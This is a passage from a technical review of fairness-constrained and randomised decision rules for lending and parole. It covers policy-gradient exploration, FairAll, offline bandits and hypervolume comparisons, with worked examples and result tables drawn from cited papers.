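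The linear program may add to the problem. Because it minimises error within the constraints, it tends to leave no margin on the constraints that bind. Sampling error alone would then break such a constraint about half the time on new data, and if several constraints bind, at least one would fail more often than that. A mixture can hit a required rate exactly, but this is of little use if the rate moves by several points when the lender applies the rule to new people.

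*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the two players different data. The model player trains on one part, and the player that sets the penalties for violating constraints measures violations on the other. A neural network may have thousands of parameters that can fit quirks in its training data, but the penalty player chooses only one number per constraint. The paper's bound on how much worse the constraints hold on new data therefore does not depend on the model's complexity.

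They tested this on simulated data designed to encourage overfitting, with the constraint that the model must find at least 97% of the positive cases. The competing method used both parts of the data for both players, so it trained on just as many records. Splitting the data between the players brought the test results closer to the constraint but slightly reduced accuracy. The benefit was greatest for the largest neural network and smallest for linear models. A lender can also train with a stricter constraint than it needs, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues recommend. Neither remedy requires a randomised final rule.

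### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The reductions algorithm is still a standard point of comparison. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) counts it among the most popular methods for fair training because the widely used software libraries AIF360 and Fairlearn both include it. One of the deterministic alternatives in the same paper adds a weighted penalty to the training objective, equal to the squared gap in acceptance rates times a fixed weight. This gives one model for each weight, much as grid search gives one for each Lagrange multiplier. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reductions algorithm to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

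*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares the reductions mixture with grid search on synthetic data, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Of the methods applied during training, only the mixture consistently improved fairness, and it largely preserved accuracy. Its fairness gains were modest, and smaller than those from changing the data before training or adjusting the predictions afterwards. The mixture's advantage over grid search is some evidence for mixing, but grid search also tries only a limited set of weights on the fairness constraints, so its worse results may come from the poorer search.

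Some recent methods make the final rule deterministic, or nearly so. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) averages the constraint penalty over training and then trains one more model with the penalty fixed at that average, even though this may reduce accuracy or slightly violate the constraint. With only two scorecards to choose from, this would fail badly, because the right penalty would return one of the two unfair rules. With a flexible model, the accuracy loss and the violation may be small. The paper's method for adjusting finished predictions already produces an almost deterministic classifier.

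Xian and Zhao's rule adds only a tiny amount of noise to each score, and they report that it outperforms existing training-time methods when the fairness requirement is strict. They also cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which adjusting finished scores gave better trade-offs on real data. If randomising among whole models were an important source of accuracy, it should help most under strict requirements.

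Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) note that there is still no widely accepted method for training deep neural networks under constraints. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, they built a benchmark from American census data and compared three algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

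## Simulated deployment: learning randomised policies by gradient ascent

The training methods in the previous section need a dataset that records every person's outcome, which a lender with selective labels does not have. Kilbertus and colleagues developed an algorithm for this situation and tested it in simulations where a computer model generates the applicants and their outcomes.

The algorithm uses gradient ascent, which is like gradient descent but increases an objective instead of reducing an error. Randomised rules suit this method because the probability of acceptance changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas a strict cut-off has no useful gradient. The lender can therefore estimate how to change the parameters to improve its rule. Randomising also provides data about people whom a strict cut-off would exclude.

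### The objective and the logistic policy

The lender maximises its utility minus a penalty for unequal treatment:

objective = utility − (λ/2) · (benefit to A − benefit to B)²

Under demographic parity, a group's benefit is its acceptance rate, and λ sets the price of unfairness. For the first lender in this report, with 100 applicants in each group and c = 0.7, three deterministic rules compare as follows:

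| Rule | Utility per applicant | Gap in acceptance rates | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.7 | 0.100 | 28 points | 0.061 | −0.292 |
| Cut-off of 0.9 in A, 0.7 in B | 0.089 | 14 points | 0.079 | −0.009 |
| Demographic parity | 0.075 | 0 points | 0.075 | 0.075 |

With λ = 1, the best of the three closes only half the gap. The penalty depends on the square of the gap, so it is very weak when the gap is small, and near-exact parity can require a large λ. Kilbertus and colleagues tried values of λ up to 10,000 in their synthetic experiments.

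The *logistic policy* adds up the applicant's features, each multiplied by a parameter, and turns the sum s into a probability:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −1.1 gives 25% and −11 gives about 0.002%. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, so every logistic policy is an exploring policy. But if training multiplies all the parameters by ten, an applicant's 25% chance of acceptance drops to about 0.002%, and the policy is almost a cut-off. The randomness can fade in this way as the lender learns. The lender then loses less on bad loans, but it also learns very little about the people it has almost stopped accepting.

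### How one loan changes the policy

If the lender raises an applicant's acceptance probability slightly, its expected utility changes by the increase times (y − c). The gradient of the utility is therefore the average of ∇π · (y − c), where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each policy parameter. The log-derivative trick rewrites ∇π as π · ∇log π. The gradient then becomes an average over decisions drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling decisions.

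The data come from an older policy, π₀, which accepted some kinds of people more often than others. As in the earlier example of the exploring lender, each loan therefore counts for 1/π₀ applicants. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient is:

E[d · (y − c) / π₀ · ∇log π]

The average is over the loans that the old policy made. For each loan, d is a simulated decision drawn from the new policy for the same applicant. For the logistic policy, ∇log π is (1 − π) times the feature vector, which is a constant 1 followed by the applicant's features.

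Suppose that both the old and the new policy accept an applicant with probability 0.25, and that c = 0.7.

| Step | Loan repaid | Loan defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loan, y − c | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Divided by the past probability of 0.25 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Multiplied by 1 − 0.25 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Averaged over the pretend decision | 0.225 | −0.525 |

The program multiplies the feature vector by the number in the third row if the simulated decision is to accept, and by 0 otherwise. The last row gives the average over these decisions, a quarter of which are to accept. A program could use that average directly and avoid some noise, but Kilbertus and colleagues draw the decision at random.

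If the feature vector is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the average contribution of a repaid loan adds 0.0225 to the first parameter and 0.045 to the second. This raises the applicant's acceptance probability from 25% to about 27%. A default instead lowers it to about 20%. If 70% of such borrowers repay, the updates from repayments and defaults cancel, as expected when c = 0.7.

The fairness penalty adds a second term to the gradient, which lowers acceptance probabilities in the group with the higher rate and raises them in the other, in proportion to the gap between the rates. The policies in these experiments do not use group membership as an input, so this term can act only through features that differ between the groups.

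The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Deploy the current policy and draw a decision for each of N applicants.
2. Record the features and outcomes of the people accepted.
3. Update the parameters many times, using small random batches of these records and the acceptance probabilities from step 1.
4. Deploy the new policy and start again.

One version uses only the records from the latest deployment and another uses all the records so far. Both update the policy only between deployments, as a bank probably would.

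### Why small acceptance probabilities make learning unstable

Suppose 200 applicants have the same features and 80% of them would repay. The old policy accepted them with probability 1%, while the policy in training accepts them with probability 50%. Each repaid loan contributes 7.5 times the feature vector, and each default contributes −17.5 times. The correct total is 5 times the feature vector, which pushes the policy towards accepting more of these applicants.

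The old policy made about two loans to such people. The estimated total is 15 if both borrowers repaid, −10 if one defaulted and −35 if both did. With two loans, there is a 36% chance of at least one default, so the update will often go in the wrong direction. There is also a 13% chance that the old policy accepted none of the 200 and the lender learned nothing about them.

Kilbertus and colleagues keep their own algorithm simple but suggest three remedies from related fields. One is *clipping*, which caps the weights. A cap of 20 shrinks the three possible totals to 3, −2 and −7. This makes a single default less damaging, but the lender now treats the 200 applicants as if there were only 40.

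*Self-normalising* means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of applicants. If the old policy happened to accept four of the 200 people, the raw weights would add up to 400. Dividing by their sum corrects for this, but not for an unlucky default.

*Doubly robust* estimates start with a model's prediction for everyone and use the weighted data only to correct it. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, use this formula for the value of a new policy:

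value = average of [predicted reward under the new policy + (π/π₀) · (actual reward − predicted reward)]

The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are correct. For a lender, however, it may reduce the noise only slightly. In the example, even a perfect model of repayment would reduce the variance by only about 6%, because most of the variance comes from whether the few borrowers happen to repay.

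Keeping the probabilities from becoming so small may be more effective. Valdrighi and colleagues calculate their weights from the chance that *any* earlier policy accepted a person. A 1% chance in each of ten rounds gives a 9.6% chance of being accepted at least once, so the largest weights are about a tenth as large. They also penalise policies under which the rejected people differ too much from those accepted so far. In their lending simulation, a weak penalty let the measured fairness gap drift away from the true one during training, while one that was too strong made the lender accept too many people.

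### Randomising only among people the policy would refuse

A logistic policy sometimes refuses applicants who score as good risks, which costs the lender money and is hard to justify to those applicants. The *semi-logistic policy* avoids this by accepting everyone whose sum s is at least 0 and using the logistic probability for everyone else. An applicant with a logistic probability of 60% is certain to get a loan, while one with 25% still has a 25% chance. It is still an exploring policy, since nobody's chance is zero.

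The probability rises gradually to just under 50% and then jumps to 100%, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of the line are treated very differently.

The jump also affects learning. People above the line contribute nothing to the gradient, because a small change in the parameters leaves their probability at 1. If many of them default, the lender loses money, but those defaults do not change the policy. The lender can correct the mistake only if the outcomes of people below the line happen to move the shared parameters in the right direction. Kilbertus and colleagues' estimate of this gradient leaves out the change in utility when the line moves past someone, although they call it unbiased.

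### Two synthetic populations

Kilbertus and colleagues compared logistic and semi-logistic policies with a deterministic strategy. Under the deterministic strategy, the lender fits a logistic regression to its loans, accepts everyone whose predicted chance of the good outcome is above c, and refits the model after each step. Every experiment had 200 steps, and the results are medians over 30 runs.

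| Experiment | c | Decisions per step | Decisions in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic population | 0.142 | 32,768 | 6.6 million |
| Second synthetic population | 0.55 | 4,096 | 819,200 |
| COMPAS | 0.6 | 4,096 | 819,200 |

Applicants in the synthetic populations have a single feature x, and one group tends to have higher values than the other. In the first population, the chance of the good outcome rises steadily with x, and the best rule accepts everyone above −0.3. The exploring policies learned this cut-off. The deterministic lender started with a stricter cut-off and remained too strict. Its model fitted people with high values of x well, but it had no data on people with lower values and predicted their outcomes badly.

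The deterministic lender also ended with a larger gap in acceptance rates than the best unconstrained rule, while the exploring policies had a similar or smaller gap than that rule. A cut-off that is too high can therefore hurt both the lender and the group with lower values of x.

In the second population, the chance of the good outcome rises above c, falls below it and then rises again. The best rule accepts people in two separate ranges of x. None of the strategies can do this, because each has only one dividing line. The deterministic lender settled on a cut-off of about 5. It never received data on anyone below 4, so it could not discover the lower range. The exploring policies moved down past the dip and found the best single cut-off.

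In this population, the more profitable policy had the larger gap in acceptance rates. Exploring helps the lender better estimate who will repay, but whether this narrows the gap depends on where the overlooked good applicants are. With a large enough fairness penalty, the exploring policies reached demographic parity in both populations, though they lost some utility.

Kilbertus and colleagues designed these populations to show how a deterministic lender can get stuck, so the examples do not indicate how often real lenders get stuck or how much money they lose as a result.

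### The COMPAS experiment

Kilbertus and colleagues ran a test on real records of people in Broward County whom the COMPAS tool had assessed. The simulated decision is whether to release someone on parole, and the outcome is whether the police rearrested them within two years. At each step, the program drew 4,096 people with replacement from 80% of the records. The researchers tested each policy on the other 20%.

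The main comparison had no fairness penalty. The deterministic strategy had slightly higher utility at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After step 100, they were also ahead in *effective* utility, which counts all the gains and losses during learning, so the benefits of exploring outweighed its losses within the simulation. The gap in acceptance rates between white defendants and others was smaller under every exploring policy than under the deterministic strategy.

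Part of this reduction in the gap may come from randomisation itself. If a policy gives people above a line a 70% chance and people below it a 30% chance, the gap between the groups is only 40% as large as under a strict cut-off at the same line. Giving everyone a 50% chance would remove the gap. A smaller gap under a randomised policy therefore does not show that its estimates of the groups' risks are more accurate.

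In separate runs with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, the exploring policies could achieve demographic parity on the test records, again with lower utility.

The comparison also changes both the training objective and whether decisions are randomised. The deterministic strategy trains a model to predict outcomes and then applies a cut-off, while the exploring strategies maximise utility directly. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test a prediction model that occasionally accepts people below its cut-off, so some of the exploring strategies' advantage could come from their training objective rather than from the additional data that randomising provides.

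All the strategies began with a model trained on 500 randomly drawn records with known outcomes. This was an unusually favourable start, because a lender or parole board with a history of selective decisions would not have such a sample. It probably helped the deterministic strategy especially, since that strategy does little to fill gaps in its data.

The experiment treats the COMPAS records as the true population. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that earlier decisions probably shaped these records, and that learning about the underlying population would require deploying the policies. If police or courts treated two groups differently, and this affected who appears in the data or who was rearrested, the simulation would treat the resulting differences as real differences between the groups.

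### Using data on the people the lender refused

The algorithm discards the files of everyone it refuses. Those files contain no outcomes, but they show what kinds of people apply. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Throw It Away!* that discarding them makes learning unstable. The same person can get very different treatment depending on the training program's random starting values or the week they apply.

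FairAll compresses each person's file into a few numbers from which a neural network can approximately reconstruct it. The network receives the person's group separately, so the compressed numbers don't need to include the group. A policy that uses only these numbers should treat the groups alike without needing a fairness penalty.

FairAll first trains its network on a large set of files without outcomes, then continues training on both accepted and refused applicants while it makes decisions. The lender's profit on a refused applicant is always 0, so the program has a profit figure for everyone, even though it has no repayment outcomes for refused applicants. It needs to weight the data by past acceptance probabilities only for the part of the program that predicts outcomes.

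Rateike and colleagues compared FairAll with the method of Kilbertus and colleagues on COMPAS, on a credit dataset and on MEPS, a survey of medical spending. The starting policies were strict and revealed outcomes for only 10% to 18% of people. Each cell in this table gives the utility per 100 applicants during 200 steps of learning, followed by the average gap in acceptance rates in percentage points. The results are averages over ten runs.

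| Method | COMPAS | Credit | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues, no fairness penalty | 4.6, 14.6 | 20.4, 10.8 | 7.6, 19.1 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, with penalty | 3.6, 10.8 | 19.4, 10.2 | 6.8, 11.0 |
| FairAll without refused applicants in the second phase | 2.3, 10.7 | 16.3, 10.0 | 5.6, 10.3 |
| FairAll | 6.2, 10.4 | 20.3, 8.2 | 8.0, 10.1 |

FairAll uses a neural network, while the competing policies are logistic models, so the differences in the first two rows could partly reflect the type of model. The third row is more informative because it uses the same kind of network. Adding the refused applicants raised utility on all three datasets and slightly reduced the gaps.

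The evidence for greater stability is weaker. Rateike and colleagues measured how much the gap in acceptance rates on a fixed test set varied late in training, between steps 125 and 200. Its standard deviation was 1.0 point for FairAll and 1.8 for the penalised logistic policy on COMPAS, 3.0 and 3.6 on the credit data, and 1.8 and 2.6 on MEPS. The gap varied less under FairAll on all three datasets, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

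FairAll also assumes that the groups have the same distribution of true merit, which nobody observes, and that differences in recorded outcomes are partly due to discrimination. If this is wrong, the method may remove information that predicts repayment. Rateike and colleagues advise users to check the assumption, though the data alone cannot show whether it holds. The lender would also need many people's files, including their group membership, before making its first decision, and privacy law may not allow this.

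All the methods in the table use randomised policies. The results therefore show that a lender that randomises should keep the files of applicants it refuses, but they do not measure how much randomising helps.

### Learning from past records alone

Guo and colleagues apply policy gradients to a fixed set of past decisions, with no new deployment. They limit the difference in average *reward* between two groups, where the reward is the benefit the decision is meant to bring about. They enforce this limit with a multiplier, as in the games between models and penalties. The multiplier gives more weight in the gradient to the group with the lower average reward.

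In their most realistic example, the policy chooses one of 12 times to send a reminder to pick up a prescription. The data contain 320,120 records.

| Policy | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Trained without a constraint | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Trained with the constraint | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

With the constraint, men did two points better and women one point worse than without it, and both groups did better than under past practice. This is consistent with a setting where the best time to send a message differs between people and everyone can receive one. A lender has fewer ways to help one group without a loss to itself or to the other group.

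The constraint did not always hold. When Guo and colleagues limited the gap between education groups to 3 points in experiments on a drug-use survey, the average gap ranged from 0.9 to 5.8 points, depending on how the past decisions had been made. The prescription data have a more basic problem because the message times were not randomised. The pharmacy sent its messages as soon as the medicine was ready, and Guo and colleagues treat these times as a substitute for random ones. If the time of day was related to the kind of patient or medicine, the estimated benefits could be wrong.

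### Applicants who change in response to decisions

The simulations so far draw applicants from a fixed population. Valdrighi and colleagues instead let each decision affect the applicant's future. In their lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after a default. They train the policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that collected the data.

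Two other simulations were harder for their method than the lending one:

| Policy | Recidivism: gap, final funds | School admission: gap, final funds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a fairness constraint | 9 points, 999 | 15 points, 1,220 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues' method | 5 points, 991 | 12 points, 1,132 |
| The same, refusing everyone below a 25% chance | 2 points, 956 | 14 points, 1,158 |

The recidivism simulation compares how often decisions are correct in each group. Each policy started with funds of 1,000. With c = 0.9, releasing people was rarely worthwhile, and no policy finished with more than 1,000. One competing method ended with exactly 1,000 in every run, probably because it released nobody.

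In the school simulation, based on a Brazilian university entrance exam, no method brought the gap between the groups' pass rates below 5 points. A student's chance of passing depends mostly on where they started, so the policy has little influence on the outcome and a fairness constraint on it cannot achieve much.

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) also uses a variant of PPO. Its constraint requires the policy to produce the same expected long-run improvement in qualifications for both groups.

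In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that people stop applying. In their lending simulator, groups that the lender often refuses apply less, so the lender gets less data about them. They trained some policies with standard methods, which ignore this reaction, and others with a policy gradient that accounts for it. The standard policies ended up approving almost everyone. The policy-gradient policies did better on every measure, as expected in a simulator built around that reaction.

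The results also depended strongly on the fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, the lender met its target early and then behaved much like one that maximised only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the constraint was instead on the difference in average wealth, nearly everyone received loans, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

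This simulator assumes that borrowers who repay become richer and borrowers who default lose nothing, which probably favours the second result. Under this assumption, lending to more people can only increase their wealth. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so generous lending can do harm. Real borrowers who default can also lose their savings or homes, and a simulator that included those losses might favour a more cautious policy.

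### A constraint that makes the randomness permanent

In the set-up of Kilbertus and colleagues, the lender explores in order to find a deterministic rule. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a different constraint under which the best final policy is itself randomised. They require that similar people have similar *probabilities* of a favourable decision:

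|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Suppose there is one feature, measured from 0 to 1, and L = 5. Applicants who differ by 0.02 may then differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of acceptance. That chance can rise from 0 to 1 only over a range of at least 0.2, and everyone inside that range is accepted or refused at random. The constraint reduces the lender's profit because the lender accepts some people below its break-even point and refuses some above it. A logistic policy meets the constraint if its parameter for the feature is at most 4L, here 20, because its steepest slope is a quarter of the parameter.

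The lottery required by the constraint also produces data on both sides of the boundary. Xue and colleagues use this in an algorithm for continuous features that always deploys the policy currently estimated to be best, without added exploration. A lender with many features still needs a lot of data, because it has to learn the best shape of the transition along the whole boundary. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss from learning over T decisions with d features grows like √T for up to three features and like T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for four or more. After a million decisions, this is about 1,000 for three features and 10,000 for four.

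This constraint applies to individuals and does not guarantee equal rates across groups. If most members of one group are far below the boundary, smoothing the transition may barely change their chances.

### Delayed outcomes and human decision-makers

The simulated parole board learns every outcome before its next step, but outcomes in the COMPAS data took two years to observe. A board that waited for them before each update would need 200 years to reach step 100, the point at which the gains from exploring had offset its early losses. It could update more often using the outcomes available so far, but early on these would come mainly from people who were rearrested quickly.

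The number of cases is just as unrealistic. By step 100, the simulation had made 409,600 decisions, many of them about the same people. The version of COMPAS that Agarwal and colleagues used contains 7,918 defendants. With a training set based on that number, each person would come up about 130 times in 200 steps. A smaller institution might make too few decisions to make up for what it lost by exploring before its population changed.

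The weights also require knowing each person's past chance of acceptance exactly. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that algorithms more often inform human decision-makers than make decisions themselves. Suppose a policy recommends a loan with probability 25%, but a loan officer rejects half of these recommendations. The true chance of acceptance is 12.5%, so each loan should count for eight applicants, but the program counts it for four. Correcting the probability is not enough if the officer also relies on unrecorded interviews, as in the earlier example.

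Simulations also leave out most of the harm to the people involved. Effective utility subtracts the lender's losses on bad loans and, in the parole example, a fixed amount for releasing someone who is rearrested. It does not include the harm to a borrower who defaults or to the victim of an additional crime. Palit and colleagues point out that a live experiment on long-term harm would mean deploying rules that researchers expect to fail, which is hard to defend ethically and could violate lending law. An institution could limit a trial to small loans or low-risk cases, but it would then learn much less about the large loans and serious cases where mistakes matter most.

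## Experiments on fixed datasets: how much randomised thresholds add

In the simulations, a randomised policy collects data that a strict cut-off would miss, so its better results do not show that the final rule should be randomised. Gupta and colleagues test the final rule on its own by training a model once, freezing its scores and comparing different ways of turning those scores into decisions. The lender has nothing left to learn, so any benefit from randomising must come from the final rule itself.

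### Three utilities

Gupta and colleagues judge a rule by its effect on people's lives instead of by acceptance rates. A decision has four possible results, since the lender accepts or refuses and the applicant would or would not repay. The decision-maker's utility is its average payoff over these results. Each group of applicants also has a utility, which uses the applicants' payoffs C:

utility of group s = Σ C(d, y) · P(d, y | s)

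For loans, C is 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) proposed these numbers as an illustration in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. They reason that a default leaves the borrower in debt, while an applicant who would have repaid can probably borrow elsewhere if refused.

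The third utility belongs to a "social planner", who judges how the benefits are distributed. The planner wants either the smallest possible gap between the groups' utilities (the *egalitarian* measure) or the highest possible utility for the worst-off group (the *Rawlsian* measure, after the philosopher John Rawls).

This table uses the 200 applicants from the first lending example, but the lender now gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default.

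| Rule | Lender's total profit | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.5 | 84 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| One cut-off at 0.7 | 80 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Lottery: cut-off of 0.7 for 71% of applicants, refusal for the rest | 56 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Cut-off of 0.9 in A, 0.5 in B | 70 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

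Suppose the planner allows a gap of at most 2. A lender that must use one cut-off for everyone then has to refuse everyone, unless it is allowed to use the lottery, in which case it earns 56. If it can set a separate cut-off for each group, it earns 70 without a lottery, and both groups do better than under the lottery.

Under the Rawlsian measure, the lottery brings no improvement because 0.5 is the best single cut-off for both the lender and the worst-off group.

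### From a cut-off to a sigmoid

The randomised rules in the experiments are sigmoids. They have the same S-shaped form as the logistic policy, but their input is a finished score h:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ)))

The midpoint γ is the score at which an applicant has a 50% chance, and β is the steepness of the curve. With γ = 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.6 has a 51% chance if β is 0.5, 73% if β is 10, and more than 99.9% if β is 100. As β grows, the curve approaches a cut-off at γ.

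Gupta and colleagues try 100 midpoints and ten values of β, from 0.5 to 1,000,000. The steepest curves are effectively cut-offs, so the randomised class contains the deterministic one. It therefore cannot do worse on the data used to choose the rules, and only the size of any gain on that data is informative.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised threshold rule as a probability distribution over cut-offs. A sigmoid is also a mixture of this kind, because using one is equivalent to drawing a new cut-off for each applicant from a bell-shaped distribution centred on γ, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

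No sigmoid exactly reproduces the mixture in the table, because the mixture either applies a cut-off of 0.7 or refuses the applicant outright. Gupta and colleagues' theory covers mixtures of any two rules, but they searched only sigmoids in their experiments, so the results may understate what randomising could achieve.

### When the deterministic front bends the wrong way

A plot of the deterministic Pareto front shows the lender's profit against the gap between the groups. If the front is concave, each further reduction of the same size in the gap costs at least as much profit as the one before. If a stretch of the front bends the other way, points on the straight line between its two ends have more profit at the same gap than the rules on that stretch.

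A lottery between the two end rules does at least as well as that line. It averages the lender's profit and each group's utility under the two rules, and the gap between the averaged utilities is never larger than the average of the two gaps. The worst-off group's utility under the lottery is never lower than the average of the lowest group utilities under the two rules. Gupta and colleagues conclude that randomising extends the front if and only if some part of the deterministic front is worse than a straight line between two of its points.

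The "if" part is sound, but the "only if" part is not. The proof equates the randomised front with the straight lines that bridge the bends in the deterministic front, and a lottery can do better than those lines. In the table, a cut-off of 0.7 puts A ahead by 3.0 and refusing everyone puts B ahead by 0.4, so the gaps partly cancel when the lender mixes the two rules. At a gap of 2, the straight line allows a profit of 49, but the lottery earns 56. A lottery can therefore help even where the deterministic front has no bends to bridge.

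A search for deterministic rules can also miss those on non-convex stretches of the front. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with two fairness goals in which maximising a weighted sum misses these rules whatever the weights, while minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal finds them. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by trying every cut-off on a grid.

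### Asymmetric and misaligned payoffs

Two corollaries, based on two properties of the payoffs, are meant to help a lender judge in advance whether randomising is worth considering. The lender's payoffs are *asymmetric* if accepting a good applicant earns much more than accepting a bad one loses. The lender and a group are *misaligned* if multiplying their payoffs for each of the four possible results and adding up the products gives a negative number.

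| Measure | Randomising extends the front if |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | The lender's payoffs are asymmetric |
| Rawlsian | They are asymmetric and the lender is misaligned with at least one group |

Otherwise, according to the corollaries, the randomised and deterministic fronts coincide.

The example contradicts this for the egalitarian measure. The lender's payoffs are exactly symmetric, yet the lottery raises its profit from 0 to 56 when the gap may be at most 2. Tied scores explain only part of this gain, because a single cut-off could still earn only about 21 at that gap if the scores within each row of the original example varied slightly.

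The claim that strong asymmetry makes the slope of the front rise and fall is asserted in the proof but not derived from the distribution of scores. The shape of the front depends on that distribution as well as on the payoffs, so the corollaries are better read as a description of the experimental results.

Gupta and colleagues varied the ratio of the lender's gain to its loss in a synthetic credit dataset. They found no benefit from randomising when the gain was no larger than the loss. When the gain exceeded the loss, the egalitarian benefit grew with the ratio, whether or not the payoffs were aligned, but the Rawlsian benefit became large only when the payoffs were misaligned.

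### Measuring a whole front with one number

Gupta and colleagues want the lender and the people affected to see all the available trade-offs before choosing a rule, so they compare entire fronts using a measure called *hypervolume*. With two goals, this is the area of all combinations of scores that are no better than some rule on the front and no worse than a chosen reference point. Dividing it by the area of the rectangle between the reference point and an ideal point gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

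In the example, the reference point is a profit of 0 and a gap of 4, and the ideal is a profit of 84 and a gap of 0. The single cut-offs have a normalised hypervolume of 0.24. Lotteries between them raise this to 0.64, mostly because they give the lender options between refusing everyone and tolerating a gap of 3.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using hypervolume to compare fronts. A larger hypervolume tends to mean a wider choice of trade-offs and a front closer to the best possible one, and a front that is better than another everywhere always has a larger hypervolume.

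However, the size of a difference in hypervolume depends on the reference point. *FairRF* (2026) sets this point by adding 0.5 to the worst observed value of each measure, while Gupta and colleagues set it only slightly beyond the worst values. If the reference gap in the example were 6 instead of 4, the scores would be 0.49 and 0.76, and the benefit of the lottery would shrink from 0.40 to 0.27. Hypervolume also counts trade-offs that a lender would never choose, such as those with almost no profit.

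### Results on five datasets

Two of the five datasets are synthetic, one about credit and one about hiring, and their true outcome probabilities are known. The other three are German Credit (1,000 applications), Home Credit (98,859 loans) and MIMIC-III (4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis), and a neural network estimates the probabilities for each of them. Gupta and colleagues choose the best rules on training data and then apply them to test data.

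Each cell gives the normalised hypervolume of the deterministic rules, followed by that of the randomised ones. "Shared" rules treat all groups alike, while "separate" rules can have different parameters for each group.

| Dataset | Rule | Egalitarian, training | Egalitarian, test | Rawlsian, training | Rawlsian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | Shared | 0.26, 0.47 | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.84 |
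| Synthetic credit | Separate | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | Shared | 0.24, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Synthetic hiring | Separate | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| German Credit | Shared | 0.18, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| German Credit | Separate | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.63, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.97 |
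| Home Credit | Shared | 0.02, 0.31 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Home Credit | Separate | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| MIMIC-III | Shared | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.91 |
| MIMIC-III | Separate | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Randomising helps most when the lender must use one rule for everyone and the planner is egalitarian. On the two synthetic datasets and Home Credit, the gain is between 0.21 and 0.29 in training and is almost the same on test data. Under the Rawlsian measure, no gain exceeds 0.02.

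On the synthetic and credit data, giving each group its own cut-off instead of a shared one raises the egalitarian training score by 0.56 to 0.95, while randomising the shared rule raises it by 0.17 to 0.29. Randomising is therefore mainly useful to a lender that is not allowed to use group membership.

The two smaller real datasets give weaker support. On German Credit, the shared rule's gain drops from 0.17 on training data to 0.02 on test data. The network classified 98% of the training records correctly but only 72% of the test records. Predicting that everyone will repay would do almost as well on the test records, since 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks. The training scores were therefore much more reliable than any real lender's would be, and the rules chosen on them are a poor guide to new applicants.

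German Credit also has the largest gain on test data, from 0.63 to 0.96 for separate rules. With so few records, either result could change with a different split, and Gupta and colleagues report no range over repeated splits. For the shared rule on MIMIC-III, the deterministic front shrinks to a single point on the test data, and the randomised rules score no higher.

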